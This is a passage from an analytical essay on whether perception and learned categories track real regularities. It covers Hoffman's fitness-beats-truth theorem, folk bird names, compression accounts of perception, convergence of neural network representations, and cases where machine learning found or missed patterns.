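Food 2 is the most likely source of sensation A, and food 3 is the most likely source of B. The truth creature chooses A because food 2 has a higher payoff than food 3. But B comes from the very nutritious food 1 in 20% of cases, compared with 8% for A. The average payoff is 6.6 for B and 5 for A, so the fitness-only creature chooses B and does better.

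The theorem assumes that both creatures know the payoff of every state of the world and its prior probability, meaning how common it is before any sensation. Payoffs can't be negative, and the prior has to vary continuously if the states do. Otherwise payoffs and priors can be almost anything, and neither has to bear any relation to the other. Prakash and colleagues conclude that, over all such payoffs and priors, the probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates is at least

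(n − 3)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of possible sensations. This is one third for four sensations and 98% for 101.

The proof gets this figure by counting the ways the two creatures could prefer the same sensation, as if their preferences were unrelated. But if each sensation has only one possible cause, the truth creature always guesses right and both creatures always make the same choice, however many sensations there are, so the formula can't hold. It is more plausible when each sensation has many possible causes with very different payoffs.

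Even then, the fitness-only creature wins because it uses more information about the world. It takes account of every possible cause, while its rival acts only on its best guess. Prakash and colleagues reply that they put both strategies in this form only to allow a fair contest, and that real perceivers make inferences about their own representations instead of about the world. They may be right about real perceivers, but that claim doesn't follow from the theorem.

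The assumption about payoffs is also doubtful. Prakash and colleagues point out that functions that rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, vastly outnumber those that only rise or only fall. But most mathematically possible functions are so erratic that knowing the payoff of 50 litres of water would not help predict the payoff of 51. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem has the same problem, because it also gives every possibility equal weight. Real payoffs usually change gradually, so perceiving amounts is useful.

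### Animals with more than one goal

A stick can serve as firewood, a weapon or a tent pole, and the best stick for one purpose may be useless for another. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, argue that having such varied goals changes which kind of perception evolves. They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools and finds the best food in fresh ones. If very fresh and very salty pools look alike to it because both are bad for eggs, it can't tell where to feed.

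They tested this by simulating evolution. Each creature saw each of eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green, and could not change which amounts looked red or green when its goal changed. Its payoffs determined how many offspring it had, and each offspring inherited its colouring of the amounts, with occasional mutations. Perception counted as veridical, or true to the world, if all the red amounts were smaller than all the green ones, or vice versa. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings meet this condition.

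With a single goal, veridical perception was the most common type after 1,500 generations in only 8% of the simulations. The figure was 12% with five goals, over half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With just two goals, veridical perception was the most common type in every simulation if the goals were so different that their payoff curves barely overlapped, and in 91% if the curves overlapped by half.

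These are good results, but they use "veridical" in a very weak sense. It applies even to a creature that sorts eleven amounts into just two groups, smaller and larger, and so perceives little of the world as it is. The argument also depends on the disputed assumption that goals do not change how things look. Some psychologists have reported, for example, that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. Berke and colleagues cite a later experiment in which the effect vanished when people had another explanation for the backpack.

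Martínez reaches a similar conclusion with two sources of information instead of many goals. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In his model, the best strength of smell is 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark, where a smell of 0.2 is almost worthless. The beetle can't smell the bark's colour. If its sense of smell encodes strengths in order, and the beetle prefers weak smells on dark bark and strong ones on light bark, the average payoff is 0.66. With the better of the two payoff-based codes Martínez tried, the average is 0.44. The ordered code does better once each of the two best strengths is more than roughly one standard deviation from the middle of the scale.

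Berke and colleagues note that Hoffman and Singh saw "no principled reason why" additional goals should favour truth but left the question open. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. But when a frog that perceives only fitness switches from laying eggs to feeding, it has to recalculate its averages, and for that it needs the probabilities of different salt levels. If it perceives only "good for eggs", it doesn't have those probabilities. The reply therefore defends the theorem by assuming that the frog has information an interface was supposed to hide.

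An animal with a single goal can also perceive something real. If equally few eggs hatch in slightly too fresh and slightly too salty water, a frog that sees the two as the same has registered a regularity about water and eggs that would hold even if no frog noticed it. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen made a related objection, that the interface theory itself describes accurate perception of payoffs. Hoffman rejects this objection in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019).

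In Wimsatt's example, an anteater registers ant-covered areas, while an insect-eating bird registers single insects. An anteater eats many thousands of ants a day, so one ant hardly matters to it, but the number of ants in a patch does. The bird catches insects one at a time, so it needs to know where each one is. Applied to animals, the selection answer is that the density of ants is as real as the position of an ant, and that which of them an animal registers depends on how it feeds.

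### Whether the theory undermines itself

In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman writes that space, time, physical objects and causality are adaptations of our species, not insights into reality. But the evidence for natural selection comes from observing physical objects, such as fossils and beaks. If these observations reveal nothing about the world, biologists have no good reason to believe in natural selection, and Hoffman loses his reason for distrusting perception.

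The Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* discusses a version of this worry. The critic Hummel had objected that if the theory is true, nobody can ever know it. Hoffman's side replies that the same applies to every scientific theory, because data never prove a theory. This answer is weak because, although all theories lack proof, most don't give people a reason to distrust the observations that support them.

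Hoffman has a better defence, which is to accept the standard picture of evolution for the sake of argument and try to show that it is self-defeating. The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* allows this because it states the theorem conditionally: if perception involves inferring states of the objective world, then a creature that ignores those states and pursues payoffs does better. But such an argument shows only that at least one of its assumptions is false, and the assumption about arbitrary payoffs is an obvious candidate.

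The more modest claim that evolution sometimes simplifies or distorts perception does not undermine itself. Hoffman can describe the jewel beetle's mistake because people can tell a bottle from a beetle.

### Bird names in New Guinea

If people with different languages and ways of life divide up living things in the same way, local needs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The zoologist Ernst Mayr informally compared local and scientific classifications while collecting birds in New Guinea in the late 1920s. Mayr told the Academy of Achievement that he lent guns to local hunters and wrote down their name for each bird next to its Latin name. He recorded 137 species and 136 local names, and the only mismatch was that two small green warblers shared a name. When he asked for more of a rare bird by its local name, the hunters brought back that bird and not a common one.

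Jared Diamond later studied the Fore, another New Guinea people, and found that they had 110 names for 120 bird species, with some similar species sharing a name. In the Star Mountains, a guide named Robert Uropka told Diamond about a rare bird, the *densiki*, which was smaller and greyer than the common *sewi* and held its tail higher. Uropka twice found one for him, and it turned out to be a separate, little-known species of honeyeater. This is better evidence than a count of names, because Uropka had correctly distinguished the two species before Diamond had seen the difference.

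The anthropologist Scott Atran concluded from work of this kind that people in every culture sort plants and animals into groups like "robin" and "raccoon", which biologists generally recognise as populations that interbreed and share a way of life.

Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, checked the agreement systematically in three unrelated languages. They counted a name as a match if the birds it covers form a complete branch of a scientific classification published in 1974:

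| Language | Names | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Anindilyakwa (Australia) | 77 | 55 (71%) |
| Tlingit (Alaska) | 86 | 76 (88%) |
| Zapotec (Mexico) | 68 | 51 (75%) |

Any name that covers exactly one species automatically counts as a match. The Tlingit data contain 130 species, so if each has only one name, at least 42 of the 86 names must cover a single species. The mismatches include the Anindilyakwa name *yukwurrijija*, which covers two kites, an eagle and the black falcon, but not the brown falcon.

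### What all human observers share

The agreement could reflect the structure of the living world or the way humans see it. Zoologists have the same visual system as everyone else, and it has sometimes misled them. European scientists thought the "wrens", "warblers" and "creepers" of New Guinea and Australia were relatives of the European birds they resemble. DNA studies in the late twentieth century showed that the New Guinean and Australian birds belong to separate families.

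Wilson and Kemp reasoned that if shared eyesight explains the agreement, folk names should fit older classifications, based on visible features, better than newer ones based on genes. They used each classification to predict whether two birds share a name, and the 1974 classification did better than its 2023 edition or an evolutionary tree. Adding eleven body measurements, such as weight and beak length, improved the predictions. For the little eagle and the whistling kite, which are both called *yukwurrijija*, the predicted probability of a shared name rose from 39% to 66%.

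Wilson and Kemp conclude that human perception explains the agreement better than the structure of the world does. The evidence for the effect of body shape is strong, but the advantage of the 1974 edition is less certain. When they compared whole categories, only a handful fitted one edition better than the other, and in Zapotec the 2023 edition did slightly better. Comparing pairs of birds gives a clearer result, but partly because 190 species make 17,955 pairs, which are far from independent.

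Their conclusion also draws a false contrast, because classifications by body shape and by ancestry both describe real structures. Weight and beak length are as much a part of the world as ancestry, and they affect what a bird can eat. People happen to see body shape more easily. Local people also sometimes recognize distinctions that biologists miss. The Iban of Borneo had long distinguished two kinds of marang tree, which Western scientists treated as one until a recent genetic study.

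Species divisions can also be checked without relying on human eyes. Mayr defined species as populations that interbreed with one another but not with other populations. By this definition, birds maintain the divisions through their choice of mates, and many birds see ultraviolet light, which people can't.

But cultures agree only on some categories. Ludwig, in *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, argues that this mixture of agreement and disagreement doesn't fit the usual philosophical accounts of how folk concepts relate to natural kinds. The Anindilyakwa language has no word for birds as a whole, and its word *wurrajija* covers birds, bats and most kinds of insects. Ludwig and Weiskopf report that researchers find less agreement about soils and landscapes than about species. People classify landscapes partly by their water and rock, and partly by their uses for farming, shelter, navigation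 and ritual.

The theorem about natural latents suggests why classifying species differs from classifying soils. Beak, song, plumage and size each indicate a bird's species, so observers who attend to different features tend to arrive at the same groups. Soils, however, often grade into one another, and a farmer and a potter may have good reason to divide them differently. Bird names are therefore good evidence that some everyday categories are discovered, but poor evidence about everyday categories in general.

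### Doors and compressed sensations

In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest* (2025), the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski gives an account of how people come to have everyday categories. He applies Dennett's compression criterion to the signals the brain receives from the senses. On his view, tigers, doors and selves are patterns that the brain finds by compressing these signals.

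He uses a rule that statisticians call minimum description length. As with Dennett's bar code, one adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to correct its errors, and then chooses the model with the smallest total. His example is the string 0110111001101110. Leaving out the cost of the word "repeat" and charging one bit per error, he compares three models:

| Model | Bits for the model | Errors | Total |
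|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| List the whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The model with the smallest total description length is also the most probable one if the code gives shorter descriptions to more probable things. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain approximates this calculation by constantly predicting its sensory input and revising its model to reduce the errors. On this theory, perceiving a door means predicting that it will still look like a door from other angles, sound a certain way if you knock on it and resist if you push it.

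The rule can choose only among the models somebody has thought of. In Gładziejewski's example it selects 01101111, but repeating 01101110 twice reproduces the string exactly and takes only 8 bits. A brain that compresses its input as well as it can may likewise miss a better pattern.

Like Dennett, Gładziejewski holds that the patterns in a signal exist regardless of what anyone decides, while people's goals and limits determine which patterns they use. This is the selection answer, but he applies it only to the world as it appears to us. If a computer sent the same signals to a brain in a vat, the brain would find the same doors in them, and he accepts that those doors would be as real as ours.

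The account still implies that whatever produces our orderly sensations, whether wood and hinges or a computer, has a good deal of order of its own, because random sources almost never produce data that can be compressed much.

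## Trained neural networks as other observers

Gładziejewski's theory concerns brains, and all human brains receive signals from similar eyes and ears. Engineers can train neural networks on very different inputs, such as text alone, photographs alone or the coordinates of atoms. If networks trained on different inputs still group things alike, human senses can't be the whole explanation for that grouping. People have also been missing a regularity if a network predicts well from features that nobody has noticed.

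### How to compare two networks

A neural network converts its input into numbers, layer by layer. A researcher can feed in a photograph of a beagle and record the numbers that one layer produces, usually hundreds or thousands. These numbers are the network's representation of the photograph at that layer, and they define a point in a space with one dimension per number. Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, because training adjusts the network's connections automatically to make its outputs more accurate.

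The numbers from two networks don't correspond one to one. One network may produce 768 and another 4,096, and the fifth number in one has no reason to mean the same as the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore compare relations between items. They give both networks the same n items and find each item's k nearest neighbours, the k other items whose points lie closest to it. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbours of item i in networks A and B, the score is the average over all items of

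|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share.

Researchers can use captioned photographs to compare an image network with a text network. Suppose k is 3, and the image network places the photograph of the beagle closest to those of a spaniel, a fox and a sofa. The text network places the beagle's caption closest to the captions for the spaniel, the fox and a kennel. Two of the three neighbours match, so the score for this item is 0.67. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) on average. Since each network has many layers, researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

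### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

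Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks. Those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weak ones differed from the others and from one another. Huh and colleagues also compared language networks with vision networks on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours (the items it represented as most similar) matched those of the vision networks. However, the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the networks shared an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance among 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with most of the differences still to explain.

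Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why the representations in neural networks converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The first reason resembles Berke and colleagues' finding about simulated animals with many goals. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for a single purpose may not converge.

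They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur close together and things that don't. With enough data, the similarity such a network gives to two events a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If a and b each occur 1% of the time and occur together 0.5% of the time, the ratio in brackets is 50. Replacing every image with its description doesn't change how often events occur together, so a network for text and a network for images arrive at the same similarities. Colours give some support to this. Networks that learned only which words occur together in text produced roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive, and so did calculations of which colours occur together in photographs.

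Real images and texts don't match one to one. As Huh and colleagues point out, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys the experience of watching a total eclipse. They expect this to limit how similar the representations in image and text networks can become.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. One cause is width. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items, and they give even random numbers a high score when a network produces many numbers relative to the number of items. Another cause is depth, because the best match is likely to score higher when there are more pairs of layers to choose from. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two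 with 40 layers each allow 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. An original score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

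They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language network's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. Other overall measures also lost their trend, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

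Their comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and use them. You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) separated these two differences for the same number of pairs in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They used a global measure that ignores distances. It takes the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items and counts how many of the 1,023 links two networks share. This score also rose with the networks' ability and survived the correction for chance.

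They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks, with a parameter τ (unrelated to Gröger's) that sets how strict the comparison is:

| τ | Credit for a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Score for connecting links remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

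Some fall in agreement is inevitable, since stricter settings penalise every mismatch more heavily. More tellingly, the tendency of better networks to agree more also weakened as settings became stricter. You et al. conclude that networks converge on relations at both local and global scales, and much less on distances.

This is good evidence about distances, but the global result is less impressive. The shortest set of links connecting all the items always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links are local. It is therefore unsurprising that the global and neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

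### Agreement about categories

With only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. If the collection contains only one other dog, both networks will probably place the beagle next to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, an image network may reasonably match a car with another seen from the same angle, while a text network may just as reasonably match the first car's caption with one that names the same model.

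*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that at least part of this fall occurs because a fixed number of neighbours tests agreement at a finer scale as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but only the closest 0.00007% of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues found that the score stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. But pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections with small numbers of neighbours. Fine-grained agreement is therefore possible, but text and image networks don't reach it with each other.

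Koepke and colleagues used another AI system to write captions of up to 500 words, but longer captions stopped improving agreement after 100 to 250 words. Distances between the average positions of whole categories had a correlation of 0.79 across the two kinds of network, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. For individual pictures, agreement was only 51% to 58% of the level between vision networks. Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of network to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular species perceives it.

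They also tested 55 language networks and found that recent ones matched vision networks less well than the original trend predicted. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), found that caption quality matters. Across 21 language networks, the correlation between general-knowledge test scores and agreement with a vision network was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 with detailed descriptions people had written for the pictures. It was still 0.59 when those descriptions were shortened to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test had no significant correlation with agreement, perhaps because mathematics has little to do with what pictures show.

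With good captions, the neighbour score between text and image networks exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used about a thousand pictures at a time, so their results concern coarse agreement and don't contradict the collapse on larger collections.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree on neighbours but not distances. On their account, an object has a few of many possible attributes, and its representation is roughly the sum of one term for each. A beagle might be the sum of "dog", "small" and "brown". Objects that share many attributes are neighbours in every good network, but each network weights the attributes differently, so the distances differ. As the account predicts, the attributes they extracted from the networks usually matched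 better across networks than the full representations did.

They also found that language networks agree more about common words than rare ones. The results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times as common has a tenth of the noise. Errors shrink with sample size in the same way when several people estimate the same quantity from separate samples.

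The agreement about categories is also roughly what the theorem about natural latents would predict, since a picture and its caption both contain information about the kind of object. Finer details often appear in only one of them.

### Whether the agreement comes from people

People photograph what interests them, with cameras that record the light human eyes can see, and they describe it in words that already divide the world into dogs, cars and chairs. Two networks trained on such photographs and text might agree because both have learned human categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may add to this effect because they often try to build systems that reason as people do.

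Comparisons with brains can't remove this worry, and their results are mixed. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scan studies. Several found that larger language networks predict brain activity better, but one found that this advantage shrank or reversed after correcting for the greater quantity of numbers that larger networks produce. Another found that a network trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity almost as well as one trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues think the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis overall. But brains and language networks both learn from human language, so they would be likely to agree even if the categories were purely human.

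Better evidence comes from networks trained on things far smaller than anything people see. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 networks for molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of letters and others as the positions of its atoms. The representations of these two kinds scored higher for similarity than those of the best pairs of vision and language networks did on a related measure. Among networks that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations closer to that of the most accurate network.

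So convergence is not confined to objects of human size. The evidence is weaker on whether it depends on human data, because many of these networks learned from simulations that scientists had designed. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that a network's training data influenced its representation more than its design did. When they tested networks on structures very different from those in training, nearly all produced similar representations that contained little information. On some overall measures the networks agreed more even though their predictions got worse, so two observers can agree because both have missed the same things.

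Li, Ma and colleagues, in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), tested networks that predict what will happen next in a simulated environment. The five tasks included finding a way through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. Each system combined an existing image network, which stayed fixed, with a new network that learned to predict the results of actions. The researchers compared each prediction network with the one in a reference system that planned well. In most tasks, the prediction networks built on two rather different image networks, SigLIP and MAE, grew more similar to the reference network as training went on.

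A system built on ResNet, an older image network design, remained the least similar to the reference system in all five tasks. Its poor performance on most of them could explain the difference, but it solved the maze 76% of the time, compared with 72% for a close relative of the reference system. Two systems can therefore be about equally good at a task and still represent it differently.

Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one prediction network to the last three of another, training only small connecting pieces to translate between them. In the maze, every such combination succeeded at least 72% of the time. In a harder task involving a wall, one combination succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the complete systems it came from. Another combination, whose first half came from a weaker system, never succeeded. The networks evidently learn some of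 the same things about how their environment changes, though the evidence comes from only five simulated tasks.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human examples. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that simple formulas could recover many human chess concepts from the program's internal numbers, including which side has the more valuable pieces. People invented the rules of chess, but the rules don't assign values to pieces, so both AlphaZero and human players had to learn that those values matter.

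### Whether agreement shows a single reality

In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026), Landau and Keren raise a philosophical objection to the strongest version of the Platonic hypothesis, using a puzzle that Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a person sees a dog, but sometimes occurs when they see a horse in bad light. It seems natural to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes a mistake. But the state correlates even more reliably with "a dog, or a horse in bad light" than with "a dog", so statistics about when it occurs can't explain why it represents dogs.

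Landau and Keren favour theories in which what a state represents depends on what it is for. If the rest of the system uses the state to deal with dogs, and learned to do so because that worked, then the state represents dogs. Neighbour scores show that two networks arrange items alike, but not how either network uses its states or why it learned to use them that way. Both networks could have learned similar useful structures without either representing the structure of reality.

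They suggest that Gröger's corrections show the problem in practice, since large networks can appear to agree by accident. That link is weak, because chance agreement is a separate problem from uncertainty about what the networks are responding to. Even if two networks had identical neighbours for every item, we couldn't tell from this whether both were responding to dogs or to the kinds of places where people photograph dogs.

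Their main argument is right about inferring a single underlying reality from agreement, but it matters less to whether a particular regularity exists. A network that predicts new cases better than chance has found something that carries over from old cases to new ones, whatever its internal states represent.

### Features that people don't notice

Networks have also found regularities that people overlooked. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to a photograph's pixels, hardly visible to people, could make a network classify a dog as a cat, and most regarded this as a malfunction.

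Ilyas and colleagues started with a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered each training photograph very slightly until a network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen kind, then relabelled it as that kind. To a person, nearly all the photographs now had the wrong labels. A new network trained on them classified 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version, they always changed each kind to the same wrong kind, so that the visible shapes would mislead the new network. It still got 44% right. The slight changes that made the first network label a photograph "cat" must therefore have contained something that really does occur in photographs of cats.

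Later work has made these features look less important. In a discussion of the paper that same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed tiny changes that fooled networks without containing any useful feature, so some of these changes are malfunctions. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, so they do poorly on the convergence test. The training and test photographs also came from the same collection, so the features might partly reflect how people gathered and shrunk the pictures.

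In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they could also identify, almost without error, which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped with the diagnosis. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. The link between hospital and pneumonia was also a fact about the world, but it did not extend to other hospitals. It is therefore more useful to ask how widely a feature holds than whether it belongs to the world or to the data, and researchers can test this by collecting new data in a different way.

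The best-known medical example has largely passed this test. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the retina from more than 280,000 patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues tested a similar network on patients from a different source, and it was right about 79% of the time, which was lower than on its original data but well above chance.

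People have since learned part of what the networks detect. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues used images of what influenced such a network to propose 14 differences between male and female eyes. Nine of these appeared in a second set of photographs, and five of the nine in a third. Men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, for example, and were darker around the optic nerve. After learning about these differences, 26 eye doctors who had started at chance could tell the sexes apart significantly better. The regularity existed before doctors noticed it, and they had missed it partly because they had no reason to look.

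Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns corresponding to concepts absent from human chess games. They kept only the concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four chess grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that used these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often the second time. The study used few positions and had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have picked up the program's general style. Even so, after decades of studying chess, they had apparently overlooked ideas they were able to learn.

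These cases support the selection answer, although none of them is a regularity that people cannot register. The doctors and grandmasters improved with training, so they had lacked only a reason to look or a good example. The pixel features are the best candidate for something beyond human perception, but their importance is also the most doubtful.

### Prediction without the law

A network can also predict well without registering a regularity that people know. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues described an example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted later positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains all these orbits with the single formula

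F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this law by training it a little further to predict the forces. A network that had organised its knowledge around the law should find this easy, but this one predicted them poorly. When a computer searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, the result looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb that worked for particular groups of orbits.

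Successful prediction doesn't show that an observer has found the most general regularity. Because an orbit repeats, someone with a long record of a planet's positions can predict where it will go next without thinking about mass or force. Newton's law becomes valuable when the problem changes, for instance when a second planet comes close or somebody wants to launch a rocket.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues found that what the network learns depends on how it is set up. With some changes to its training, a similar network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also let it see only the most recent positions, it began to represent forces and so arrived at the more general law. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's suspicion that limited observers are the ones who need good summaries. The limit explains why the network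 came to use forces, but the force on a planet does not depend on the network's memory.

In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues built a system that discovered workable variables people could only partly interpret. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, they trained networks on videos of moving objects to predict the next frames after compressing each scene into as few numbers as possible. One video showed a double pendulum, a rod hanging from the end of another rod. Physicists describe its state with four numbers, the angle and turning speed of each rod. The system's estimate was 4.7. Two of its variables seemed to correspond loosely to the angles, but nobody could work out what the others meant. For a video of flames, it found about 24 variables, and physicists have no standard list to compare them with.

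When Chen and colleagues restarted the system, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different. This can happen because there are countless ways to mix the four numbers without losing information. As with Gell-Mann and Hartle's realms, switching between these mixtures does not produce a rival set of laws. The number of variables is a fact about the pendulum, while the choice among equivalent sets depends on the observer. Physicists prefer angles and speeds because these variables make the equations short and also work for other objects.

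### Where machines found little

Machines don't always find regularities that people have missed. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children at the age of 15, including their school grades and whether their families had been evicted. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information about more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers scored the predictions against outcomes they had kept secret.

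For grades and material hardship, the best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation between families, so their typical error was about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, the best predictions explained about 5%, which made the typical error about 2.5% smaller. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables an expert had chosen. Different methods also tended to be wrong about the same families.

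This convergence suggests that the teams had not simply used the wrong methods, but it doesn't show that the lives themselves are so unpredictable. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues published interviews with 40 of the families and distinguished two sources of error. Some errors come from information missing from the data, such as events after the last survey or facts nobody asked about. Others arise because a few thousand families are too few to learn complicated patterns from.

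Larger data sets can help with some outcomes. Also in 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a network on the records of about six million people in Denmark, including their jobs, incomes and visits to doctors. It predicted who would die within four years better than simpler methods. But it predicted deaths in middle age rather than school grades, and the Danish records are far more detailed, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. The machines' predictions for the American children gave no sign of a strong regularity in the surveys that social scientists had missed.
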